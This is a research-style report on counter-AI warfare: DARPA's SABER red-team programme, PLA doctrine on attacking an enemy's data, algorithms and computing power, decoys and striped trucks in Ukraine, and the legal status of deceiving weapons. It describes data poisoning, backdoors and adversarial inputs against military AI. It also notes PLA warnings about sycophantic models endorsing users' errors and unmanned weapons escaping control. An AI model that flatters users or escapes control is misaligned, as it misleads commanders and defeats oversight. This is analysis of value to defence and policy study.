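DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, but it awarded the first known contracts the following February. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives their value as $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Kitware leads the work on physical attacks, with help from Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems.

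These contracts total about $12.6 million over two years, not much more than the Pentagon requested for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone. The figure leaves out the government team and any contracts DARPA has not announced, so the whole programme costs more.

If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would have started in June, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by early December. The drone exercise would follow in March 2027. Kitware's later contract suggests the schedule may have slipped. Neither DARPA nor the companies appear to have published any results, so SABER has not yet added to the public evidence on whether these attacks work in the field.

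### What is secret

The most interesting results may never become public, because DARPA expected the work to range from unclassified to SECRET, the middle of the three main American classification levels. A lead contractor had to be an American organisation that could store SECRET material, with at least three key managers who were US citizens and held SECRET clearances. Everyone who takes part in the exercises also needs a clearance. The guide that explains which parts of SABER are classified is itself a controlled document, and DARPA sent it only to eligible organisations that asked for it.

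University researchers can contribute to unclassified parts of the programme, but DARPA must approve anything they want to publish because it does not treat SABER as fundamental research. GARD's teams, by contrast, released their code.

It makes sense to keep flaws in a particular military vehicle secret, but outsiders then cannot check the results. Such checks matter because an attack, like a defence, can look strong just because the test happened to suit it.

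### A test kit that could become a weapon

DARPA presents SABER as a way to protect American forces. "Our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure", Bastian said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). But when a bidder asked whether the programme covered defence as well as attack, DARPA replied that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the systems' developers what it finds, and any repairs will have to happen outside the programme.

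SABER's main product is therefore a set of tools for making military AI fail, which could in principle work against any country's systems. DARPA's conditions make this more likely. Tools that required a model's weights would be of limited use against an enemy, and DARPA looked for bidders with experience of attacks under restricted access. It also said it wanted attacks that work against a variety of systems. According to Bastian's presentation, the two test systems differ enough in their sensors and movement that methods that succeed on both should apply to new systems.

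One bidder asked about attacking "adversarial" drones that use AI, evidently meaning enemy drones. DARPA answered that a means of attacking them was "certainly within scope".

Bastian wants the end product to be an AI agent that takes in information about a system and recommends the most effective attacks on it. The agent could help test an American drone before its purchase or plan attacks on a foreign one that an intelligence service has examined.

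DARPA's list of organisations that might take over SABER's results includes the Pentagon's operational test office, an Army office for simulation and training, and US Cyber Command. SIGNAL Media adds the National Security Agency. The first two are natural users of a testing programme. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency defend American networks and also break into foreign ones, so their inclusion does not show whether the results would be used for defence or attack.

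Glare-free printing, software that keeps a pattern effective as the light changes, and a team with field experience would be useful against almost any enemy's AI. A pattern computed for one American detector would probably do worse against an unfamiliar foreign one, unless both derive from the same public model. The United States would need a captured system or a good stand-in to adapt the pattern, and SABER's public documents do not describe a programme to build stand-ins for foreign AI.

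### What Washington has said about attacking enemy AI

American advisers and officials have called for attacks on enemy AI for years, but public laws and budgets say much less about it.

Congress has so far concentrated on the Pentagon's own AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights two provisions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. One creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI, and the other requires a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon already uses. Drafts of the 2027 act include provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities. These do not necessarily involve attacking those capabilities, since Congress often asks for assessments of foreign weapons.

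No public budget line or law seems to name attacks on enemy AI as a purpose, though classified ones may. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a summary of one DARPA budget line, lists "robustness of battlefield AI systems" among many projects. That description fits SABER, but the summary gives no amount for the project. The whole line received about $365 million in 2025, and the request for 2026 was zero. DARPA moved many projects to new budget lines that year, so the zero doesn't mean that it cancelled the work.

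In 2021 someone asked a Pentagon information centre which kinds of camouflage and deception work against AI on the battlefield. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) summarises the reply, which drew on open sources and covered flooding the light source, near-infrared light, retroreflectors, masking and images designed to confuse a model. The person who asked wanted both to build target-recognition software for American forces and to hide from rivals' software. The request is evidence of interest in the subject, but answering it did not commit the Pentagon to anything.

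The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, set up a task force on "counter autonomy". In its final report, the task force called countering an adversary's autonomous systems "a critical line of effort in future military operations". Armistead (2020) brought the report to the attention of defence researchers in *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*. Counter autonomy is broader than counter-AI, because it also includes shooting down a self-flying drone. The report states that its recommendations are not necessarily official policy.

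An earlier study by the board recommended work closer to what SABER lacks. According to The Fiscal Times' *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, the board wanted intelligence agencies to give higher priority to foreign autonomous systems, and a community of researchers to experiment with "counter-autonomy technologies, surrogates, and solutions". The surrogates would presumably be stand-ins for enemy equipment. Together with SABER's toolkit, they would give the United States most of what it needs to prepare attacks on a particular country's AI.

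Individual officers and officials have argued most bluntly for attacking military AI. Strom's thesis, which recommended investing in attacks on machine learning, was a student's work at a Marine Corps college. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, whose journal publishes naval officers' opinions, makes a similar case for deceiving the algorithms that search for American ships.

Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* quotes two Pentagon officials who spoke at a special operations conference in 2019. Mike Kramer, who worked on countering improvised weapons, said, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform." He thought the United States should "have it at their house" if there was going to be a fight over autonomy. Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency argued that a machine is "easier to defeat than a human". He called autonomy a possible Achilles'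 heel for both sides, but expected the Americans to be better at exploiting it.

Both were giving their own views. Wager's claim is too general, because the Marines' cardboard box supports it but RAND's failed patches do not. Shane Shaneman, a Carnegie Mellon researcher at the same conference, said that an opponent can work out the weaknesses of an AI that does not change, so its owners should keep adjusting the model's weights. If rivals follow that advice, an attack that the United States prepares in peacetime could stop working before it is needed.

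## The Chinese military's doctrine of counter-AI warfare

Writers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published a general scheme for attacking enemy AI, while American officials have discussed such attacks mainly in speeches and advisory reports. On 20 May 2025 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, printed "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. "Intelligentization" is the PLA's term for rebuilding its forces around AI, after earlier drives to acquire modern machinery and then computer networks. According to a summary by Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) in *PLA Watch #5*, an Asia Society newsletter, the article argues that rivals such as the United States will depend heavily on AI, so the PLA should prepare to disrupt their algorithms as well as adopt its own.

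"Doctrine" is a strong word for the PLA's ideas about counter-AI warfare. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. PLA Daily prints about seven articles on military theory a week, so a single article is weak evidence of what commanders plan to do. But the PLA does have an established theory of "system destruction", which *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes as paralysing an opponent by striking critical points such as sensors, communications and command systems. Counter-AI warfare fits this theory because an enemy's AI would be another critical point.

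### Data, algorithms and computing power

The fullest account in English is *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, by the strategist Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham, published in Defense One in November 2025. It describes a PLA Daily article from May 2025, apparently the one by Kang and Li, which divides an enemy's AI into three parts and recommends attacking all of them at once.

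| Part of the enemy's AI | Proposed attacks |
|---|---|
| Data | Feed in junk data and corrupted examples; use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another type, and even its engine vibration |
| Algorithms | Design inputs that exploit a model's weak points; upset its "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches |
| Computing power | Hit data centres and their links with missiles or cyberattacks; flood the area with electromagnetic noise that ties up processors |

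Combining deception with attacks on an enemy's data and computers makes some sense. RAND's radar detector recovered from a trick after the team retrained it, but retraining requires clean data and working computers, and an enemy that had lost either would stay fooled for longer.

The attacks on data include data poisoning, which uses corrupted training examples, and a quite different method, which uses coatings to mislead sensors. A coating that copies another vehicle's heat and radar signature well will probably fool a trained analyst too, so much of this part of the scheme is ordinary deception under a new name.

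The idea about rewards comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for how well each one worked. Developers might reward a search drone for every new object it finds. They normally use rewards only in training, so an enemy on the battlefield usually has no reward signal to disrupt. The enemy could still exploit behavior the drone learned from the rewards, perhaps by scattering objects that keep it circling over an empty valley.

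Flooding a system with false signals can delay its assessment of real targets. Suppose its software can assess 100 possible targets a minute and its sensors supply 80. If an enemy adds 60 false ones a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes 400 are waiting, and a real missile launcher that appears then will wait four minutes to be assessed. The effect depends on which part of the system is slowest. An image detector usually takes about as long to process an empty picture as a crowded one, so the extra load falls mainly on the software that tracks and compares objects, and on the people who check the results.

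Defense One also cites PLA commentary on contests between algorithms. The commentary recommends probing how an opponent's software makes decisions, scrambling the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvring in ways the software was not trained to handle. The Marines used the last of these methods when they somersaulted past DARPA's robot. A 2024 study by PLA researchers adds backdoors and adversarial attacks, both of which civilian researchers had described years earlier. Defense One gives no success rate for any of these methods and names no American system that they have defeated. The writings are good evidence that PLA authors know the research, but they don't show that the PLA could blind a particular drone.

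Fear for its nuclear forces gives China a strong reason to care about counter-AI warfare. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that American AI could help to find and strike those forces. Some of the missiles travel on trucks and survive by staying out of sight. In the Californian desert, RAND's team tried to hide a truck from surveillance AI with printed patches, but failed.

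### The decoys at Zhurihe

In an exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red side's decoys led the Blue force, which plays the enemy in Chinese exercises, to give away its firing positions. According to Defense One, Red's commander said he had filled the range with dummy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Using sensors and AI-assisted targeting, Blue mistook the decoys for Red's artillery and opened fire on them in the dark. Smoke rose from the targets, and Blue began to move its own guns in case Red fired back. Exercise control then called a halt and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

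Defense One's account is weak evidence about AI. Drawing fire to locate an enemy's guns is an old trick that works against people, and Blue's losses came from firing, regardless of whether people or software chose the targets. The article calls the targeting "AI-assisted" without explaining whether the software picked the targets, ranked them or only sharpened the images, or whether an officer approved each strike. A fair test would have repeated the attack with the AI switched off, because the AI made no difference if human analysts would have chosen the same dummies from the same sensor data.

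The account also omits the date, the number of decoys and how the umpires decided who had been hit. The winning commander supplied the explanation, and the PLA has an interest in publicising clever commanders. Blue's software was presumably Chinese as well, so the PLA could learn little about American software from its failure.

Still, the exercise shows why decoys, which RAND excluded from its study, are appealing, since a dummy gun serves its purpose once a real gun has fired at it.

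PLA units also practise identifying decoys. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed "real and fake targets" in its drills so its pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 proposes a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Neither example shows how well a fielded Chinese model performs against deception, because the drill trained people and the study only proposes a method.

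### Teaching officers to overrule the machine

In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on technology and amplify the biases in its training data. The proposed remedy, according to Defense One, is to train officers to judge when to trust an AI and when to overrule it. Instructors would add deception to simulations and run war games with people and machines, so that operators practise spotting bad advice. The instructors could then see when an officer rejected a wrong recommendation and ask why. Recent rules on how units collect, label and track data also supply material for training scenarios and performance scores.

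Scoring this kind of training requires counting the good recommendations officers reject as well as the bad ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. An officer who rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones will catch eight errors but also throw out nine good recommendations. Instructors who count only the errors caught will think the training has gone well, even if it has taught officers to distrust a useful system, which would be one aim of an enemy's counter-AI campaign.

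The training fits the PLA's stated policy on command. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that PLA Daily prefers to have people plan and AI carry out the plans, on the grounds that AI stays within set boundaries and lacks originality. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) offered ordinary sailors a similar lesson in a series for the newspaper People's Navy. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep its promise to leave commanders in charge.

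In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about AI models that bend the facts to suit their users and endorse even blatant errors (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Officers can learn to overrule advice that seems wrong, but this would not solve the problem, because a sycophantic model's advice matches what they already believe and so seems right. An enemy who knew a commander's expectations could plant evidence that confirms them, and both the commander and the model might accept it.

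### Decoys and test kits for sale

Chinese companies sell equipment for hiding real targets and creating false ones. Defense One lists full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts from JX Gauss, and camouflage from Huaqin Technology that covers radar, infrared and visible light. Yangzhou Spark offers nets, smoke generators, radar reflectors and devices that imitate a vehicle's signature. Chengdu M&S Electronics makes equipment that produces false radar targets.

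Most of these products would be on sale even without machine learning, because armies have long used inflatable vehicles and false radar echoes to deceive people. AI may increase demand for them, but a catalogue doesn't show who buys them or whether anyone has tested them against a modern detector.

The software is more specific to AI. RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates test cases designed to fool a model, much as GARD's Armory does. Qi'anxin and Tencent Cloud sell tools that monitor a language model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, tampering and leaks. The companies market all of these products as defences. Defense One argues that the products also build skill in attacking an opponent's algorithms. That is plausible, but the same argument would apply equally to IBM's public toolkit.

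### What the PLA asked to buy

Purchases are better evidence of intentions than newspaper articles because they cost money. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024 in which the PLA publicly asked companies to bid for AI-related work. They used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick these requests out of a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

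Many of the PLA's requests are for AI that improves sensing by strengthening weak signals, combining readings from several sensors and merging different types of data, such as radar, thermal images and satellite photographs. Probasco and colleagues noticed a concentration of maritime requests, including some for software to recognise submarines by sound and to help torpedoes home in on their targets. They connect this with American strength in undersea warfare.

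Other requests are for decision-support systems. Some would predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Others would help direct forces, and one request describes controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want such systems partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. Such distrust would be hard to reconcile with the training plans, which rely on the same officers to recognise when the software is wrong.

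The study describes no request for a tool to fool an enemy's AI. The closest requests are mostly about seeing through deception:

- One asks for better recognition of camouflaged people.
- Several seek to remove background clutter from sensor readings or help missiles tell a target from its surroundings.
- One wants four models for detecting deepfakes, along with three datasets to test them on.
- Others ask for algorithms to resist jamming, or face recognition that is hard to spoof.

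The PLA also requested a library of algorithms for interfering with communications and a system for producing deepfakes from material in at least ten languages. Jamming communications is electronic warfare, though, and the deepfakes would target people rather than machine-learning systems.

This is weak evidence that the PLA is not buying counter-AI tools. CSET could use only public documents, and a method for defeating a particular American system would almost certainly be secret. The study counted only requests that supported the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, so it would probably have excluded an order for inflatable radar vehicles, even if the buyer meant to fool drones with them. The data also end five months before Kang and Li's article appeared. Because some requests are vague and others cover several tasks, the researchers did not count the requests in each category,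 so the data cannot be used to compare the PLA's spending on sensing with its spending on deception.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that in 2023 and 2024 the PLA was openly seeking many systems of the kind that counter-AI could attack. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work, which suggests experiments rather than finished equipment. CSET does not know how well any of the systems performed. Other researchers can't easily check the examples, because the documents are no longer online and CSET withholds references to them.

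### Fear of the same attacks

PLA writers know that their own systems are vulnerable. Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force reviewed all of PLA Daily's articles on military theory from 2023, about 370 in total, and found that 132 mentioned the military use of AI. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he concluded that Chinese theorists are aware of these weaknesses, which some American experts had suspected them of overlooking.

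Some of the articles warn that an adversary could contaminate the data behind a language model. They also warn that reconnaissance produces large amounts of unlabelled data in which an enemy's camouflage has mixed the true with the false, and that a model trained on it will learn the wrong things. Other articles warn that unmanned weapons might escape control, start a war by accident or kill civilians. Three years earlier, PLA Daily (2020) had already warned that algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to poisoned data and that armies routinely try to break into each other's systems.

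Takagi also explains why the PLA is pursuing AI anyway. Its theorists argue that first-class armies design new forms of war while second-class armies respond to them. They compare the problems of conventional warfare to the horse manure on London's streets in the early twentieth century, which stopped mattering when cars replaced horses. New forms of war built on AI might likewise make many of those problems irrelevant. But the comparison doesn't apply to poisoned data or enemy deception, which are problems of AI itself and would matter more as the PLA came to rely on it.

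Bresnick found similar doubts in specialist journals. Of 130 Chinese articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 discussed obstacles, and PLA-affiliated authors had written 20 of those. They worried about untrustworthy AI, poor data, insecure networks and the PLA's weak testing standards. Bresnick cautions that these authors may not know about secret projects, and that censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. The complaint about testing is especially relevant to counter-AI warfare because an army that can't measure how its models behave under attack won't discover their weaknesses until an enemy exploits them. The Pentagon had much the same gap before SABER.

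The security company Recorded Future (2025) judges that the PLA has very likely adopted language models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek and is probably using them for intelligence work. It also thinks the PLA is likely to be concerned that foreign counter-intelligence agencies could use generative AI to plant false material in public sources.

### What can be said about fielded capability

None of this shows that the PLA has a working tool for fooling an American model. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, considers it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA's current forces have adopted AI. Experts interviewed by Desmarais (2026) for Euronews were similarly unsure, despite China's public displays of autonomous drones and robot dogs. If outsiders can't tell how much AI the PLA uses, they are even less able to judge how well it can defeat other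 countries' AI.

The PLA clearly has decoys and trains with them, and some would probably fool American models as well as American analysts. But the public record on computed patches, poisoned training data and backdoors contains only theory. That may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of progress, since results from a Chinese equivalent of SABER would be as hard to find as SABER's own.

### How each side uses the other's writings

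One of the main conclusions American authors draw is that the United States should protect its own AI. Defense One calls for regular red-teaming, closer control over where data comes from, and equipping opposing forces in American exercises with their own AI and deception kits. It warns of a growing "deception gap" with China, a phrase that recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a Soviet lead that American politicians campaigned on and that turned out not to exist. But the article also says that American planners have reason to expect attacks on their AI regardless of China, and that the PLA itself is learning from Ukraine, so its recommendations would be sensible even without Kang and Li's work.

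The other conclusion is that the United States should learn to deceive Chinese AI. Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in deception and "counter sensing" in response to China's improving surveillance, and holding talks on the responsible use of decision-support systems. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, is more aggressive. It proposes corrupting language models, exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders and using radio-frequency weapons against the computers that run AI. It also proposes looking for flaws using Conway's law, the observation that a system's design tends to mirror the organisation that built it. The article's approach is similar to the PLA's division into data, algorithms and computing power, but it was published in March 2025, two months before Kang and Li's article. Both sides could easily have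 arrived at the scheme independently, because any machine-learning system needs all three.

In the summary by Morris and colleagues, the Chinese case for counter-AI is based on America's growing use of AI, not on American programmes to attack AI. American authors cite China's use of AI as a reason to attack its AI systems, and its writings on counter-AI as a reason to defend their own. An American reader who mistook the PLA's theory for a fielded weapon could therefore justify a larger programme than the evidence supports, and a Chinese reader of C4ISRNET could make the same mistake.

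張's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an essay in a Taiwanese naval journal on Chinese wargaming, warns that the PLA's decision software may be able to fill in missing information and so defeat the concealment Taiwan's forces rely on. It advises the navy to develop ways to pollute the software's data and to mislead the software with decoys.

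## Deception of automated targeting in recent wars, and what the law allows

Chinese theorists write about fooling AI in a future war, while Russia and Ukraine have been trying to fool each other's sensors since at least 2023. Reports of similar tricks came from Iran in 2026. No public case clearly meets all three of these criteria: the targeted system used machine learning, the deceiver was trying to fool that system, and someone measured an effect.

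| Case | Did the target use machine learning? | Was the deception aimed at it? | Did anyone measure an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Unknown | Probably aimed at automatic seekers | No |
| Aircraft painted on Russian airfields | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Repainted Russian warships | Mostly not | Probably not | One rough comparison |
| Striped Russian trucks | Probably, alongside human operators | Very probably | No |
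| Alleged painted helicopter in Iran | Unknown | Unknown, and there may have been no deception | No |

### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine had recently acquired cruise missiles, such as Storm Shadow, that find their targets with an infrared camera. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia wanted to stop the camera's image from matching those stored in the missile.

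The headline's claim that the US military has confirmed this theory is an overstatement. The official was Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore calls tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that gives many computer-vision models difficulty. She was discussing software that searches through images, and did not mention Russia or missiles in making the point. She gave no error rates.

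Her remark is decent evidence that tyres confuse some image-analysis models, but a missile's seeker can work without machine learning, by comparing a picture with a stored template. Public reports do not establish how the seekers on Ukraine's missiles work. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to absorb blasts. If Russia did intend to fool a model, the trick fits the narrow definition of counter-AI, because journalists who looked at the satellite pictures easily recognised the bombers under the tyres.

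The tyres did not save the bombers on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near four air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. The most credible estimate, according to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025), is that the raid put 12 to 14 strategic bombers out of action; they had little protection besides tyres. But the raid was a poor test of the tyres, because pilots steered the drones by live video over Russian mobile networks and could aim at a bomber they saw under the tyres, however a model labelled it. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, software trained on museum aircraft probably helped the pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks, but there is no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously.

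### Painted aircraft and repainted ships

Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground. British intelligence identified them at nine air bases, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft* (2024). It is unknown whether they were meant to deceive missiles, satellite software or human analysts. Russian helicopters kept landing on the painted fighters, which showed that they were fake, according to Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes*.

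The Black Sea Fleet painted the bows and sterns of its warships black, apparently to make them look smaller, and drew ships on the sides of quays. The British assessment in Euromaidan Press (2024) describes the quay drawings as an attempt to confuse the people operating Ukrainian drones. Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea* gives the same purpose for the paint on the frigate Admiral Essen. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, told Business Insider that the paint was mainly meant to make a ship blend into the background when viewed through a low-quality optical sensor at very long range, which sounds like ordinary camouflage.

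One company does use AI to identify these ships, but it works from satellite radar images. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* reports that the paint does not affect the identification.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from an attack on the warship Sergei Kotov on 4 March 2024. Ukrainian sea drones filmed the ship in infrared while someone on a nearby merchant ship filmed it with an ordinary camera. In *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared*, Sutton compared the two recordings and concluded that the ship's black paint probably hid nothing from infrared sensors. The comparison covers only one ship in one attack and involved no machine-learning model. British intelligence forecast that Russia's deceptions were unlikely to reduce its losses much.

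Both sides have also used physical decoys. The War Zone reports that Ukraine has used more of them than Russia, but gives no example of one fooling a machine. In 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, doubted that an inflatable F-35 would be enough to fool an opponent's algorithms. He expected them to reject a decoy immediately unless it also copied a real aircraft's signature and daily routine.

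### Striped trucks

The strongest and most recent evidence of counter-AI in combat is from late May 2026, when photographs appeared of Russian military trucks covered in zebra stripes or swirling leaf shapes, including the tyres. Ukraine was then attacking supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones that included the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, an operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it.

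Accounts differ on how much the drones do on their own. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage from April of a Hornet with an automated targeting system striking trucks. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. In July, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) still described people flying the drones remotely. These accounts are compatible if software finds the trucks and a person decides whether to hit them.

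Stripes could still help in that arrangement, because an operator overseeing several drones may never look at a truck that the software fails to flag. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, also presumes that Russia wants to disrupt the drones' search for targets rather than their final dive.

Russia's intention is fairly clear, though the evidence comes from bloggers, not the army. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the stripes "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". The stripes would also make little sense for hiding trucks from people, because a zebra-striped truck is much easier to see than a dark green one.

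Like the Marines' cardboard box, the stripes should work because the training data probably contained nothing similar. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who made this point to RFE/RL, expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, Russia would change the paint, and Ukraine would have to retrain again. Moore had the same worry about tyres. If retraining takes six months and the enemy then puts something else on the wings, the developers gain little. Training detectors in advance on vehicles with random patches, as the ARMOR researchers did with cars, might shorten this cycle.

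No one has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, a Ukrainian drone commander promised to hit the striped vehicles, but a commander would have reason to say that whether or not the stripes worked. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thinks the result depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drones also carry thermal cameras. Newdick points out that the paint could backfire, because Ukraine could train drones to look for stripes, which nothing else on the battlefield has.

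A proper test would compare losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. The results would still be hard to interpret, because Russia knows only which trucks came back. A truck might have survived because the software missed it, the operator chose another target, or no drone was there. Ukraine has video that could distinguish these explanations, but has good reason not to release it.

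### The helicopter in Iran

On 4 March 2026 the Israeli military published a video of a strike on what it described as an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Some viewers thought the missile had hit a painting on the ground. Others pointed to the movement of the smoke as a sign that the helicopter was real, and the military did not comment, according to NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?*. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (2026) found no official confirmation that the target was a decoy.

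The other evidence for painted Iranian aircraft is worse. SeeCheck traced a widely shared picture of a strike on such paintings to an AI image generator. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found that supposed satellite views were also AI-generated, and Islam (2026), in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that another picture was made with Google's AI tools. These images misled people, but they are not good evidence that Iran deceived an AI system, and no other good evidence exists.

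Both attackers did use AI in that war. Rudaw (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the Maven system helped American forces identify 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a classified platform that searches camera feeds, payment records and other data for clues to Iranian leaders' movements. Neither account reveals whether software helped pick out the helicopter.

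The war also made the danger to civilians a public issue. According to Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February killed at least 168 people. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes growing concern about AI-supported targeting after the strike. Deceiving a targeting system can protect soldiers, but it can also send a weapon towards people who would otherwise have been safe.

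### Ruses, perfidy and attacks

No treaty deals specifically with deceiving AI, so lawyers apply the general law of armed conflict. Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, published in the International Review of the Red Cross, Kwik (2024) works out what these rules require when one side misleads the other's weapon.

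Armies may use ruses, which are deceptions that break no rule of the law of war, such as smokescreens and false radio messages. An expert manual on air and missile warfare also lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy", which Kwik thinks describes adversarial examples very well.

Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire commits perfidy. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Kwik borrows the term "simple perfidy" for perfidy that gains only a tactical benefit, such as an escape. Separate rules prohibit misusing emblems such as the red cross.

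The law of war defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy. Putting up a sticker to deceive an enemy weapon is not violent in itself, but since the spread of cyberattacks, many lawyers have judged whether an act is an attack by its consequences. On that view, putting up the sticker can be an attack if it foreseeably leads to death, injury or damage, even though the enemy's own weapon does the harm.

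Whether a deception is an attack matters because attackers have the strictest duties to protect civilians. They must check that the target is military, take every feasible step to reduce civilian harm, and hold back if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A deceiver who is not attacking must still distinguish civilians from combatants and take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Kwik fears that without a clear rule each side will call the other the attacker, and neither will take the precautions required of attackers.

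Kwik's solution is to look at what the deceiver wanted and could foresee.

| What the deceiver wants | Is it an attack by the deceiver? |
|---|---|
| The weapon hits its owner's forces | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | Yes, and it is unlawful |
| The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon becomes less accurate in general | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
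| The weapon overlooks the deceiver's forces | Normally no |

### A hidden tank, a false ambulance and a bus

Painting a pattern on a tank so that an enemy drone's model does not detect it is a ruse, much like using a camouflage net. The pattern makes the drone less likely to strike, so on the usual view it is not an attack. Some lawyers count anything that seriously harms an enemy's military operations as part of the hostilities, and on that view a very effective pattern might be an attack. Kwik thinks this would change little in practice, since hiding a tank adds little risk for civilians.

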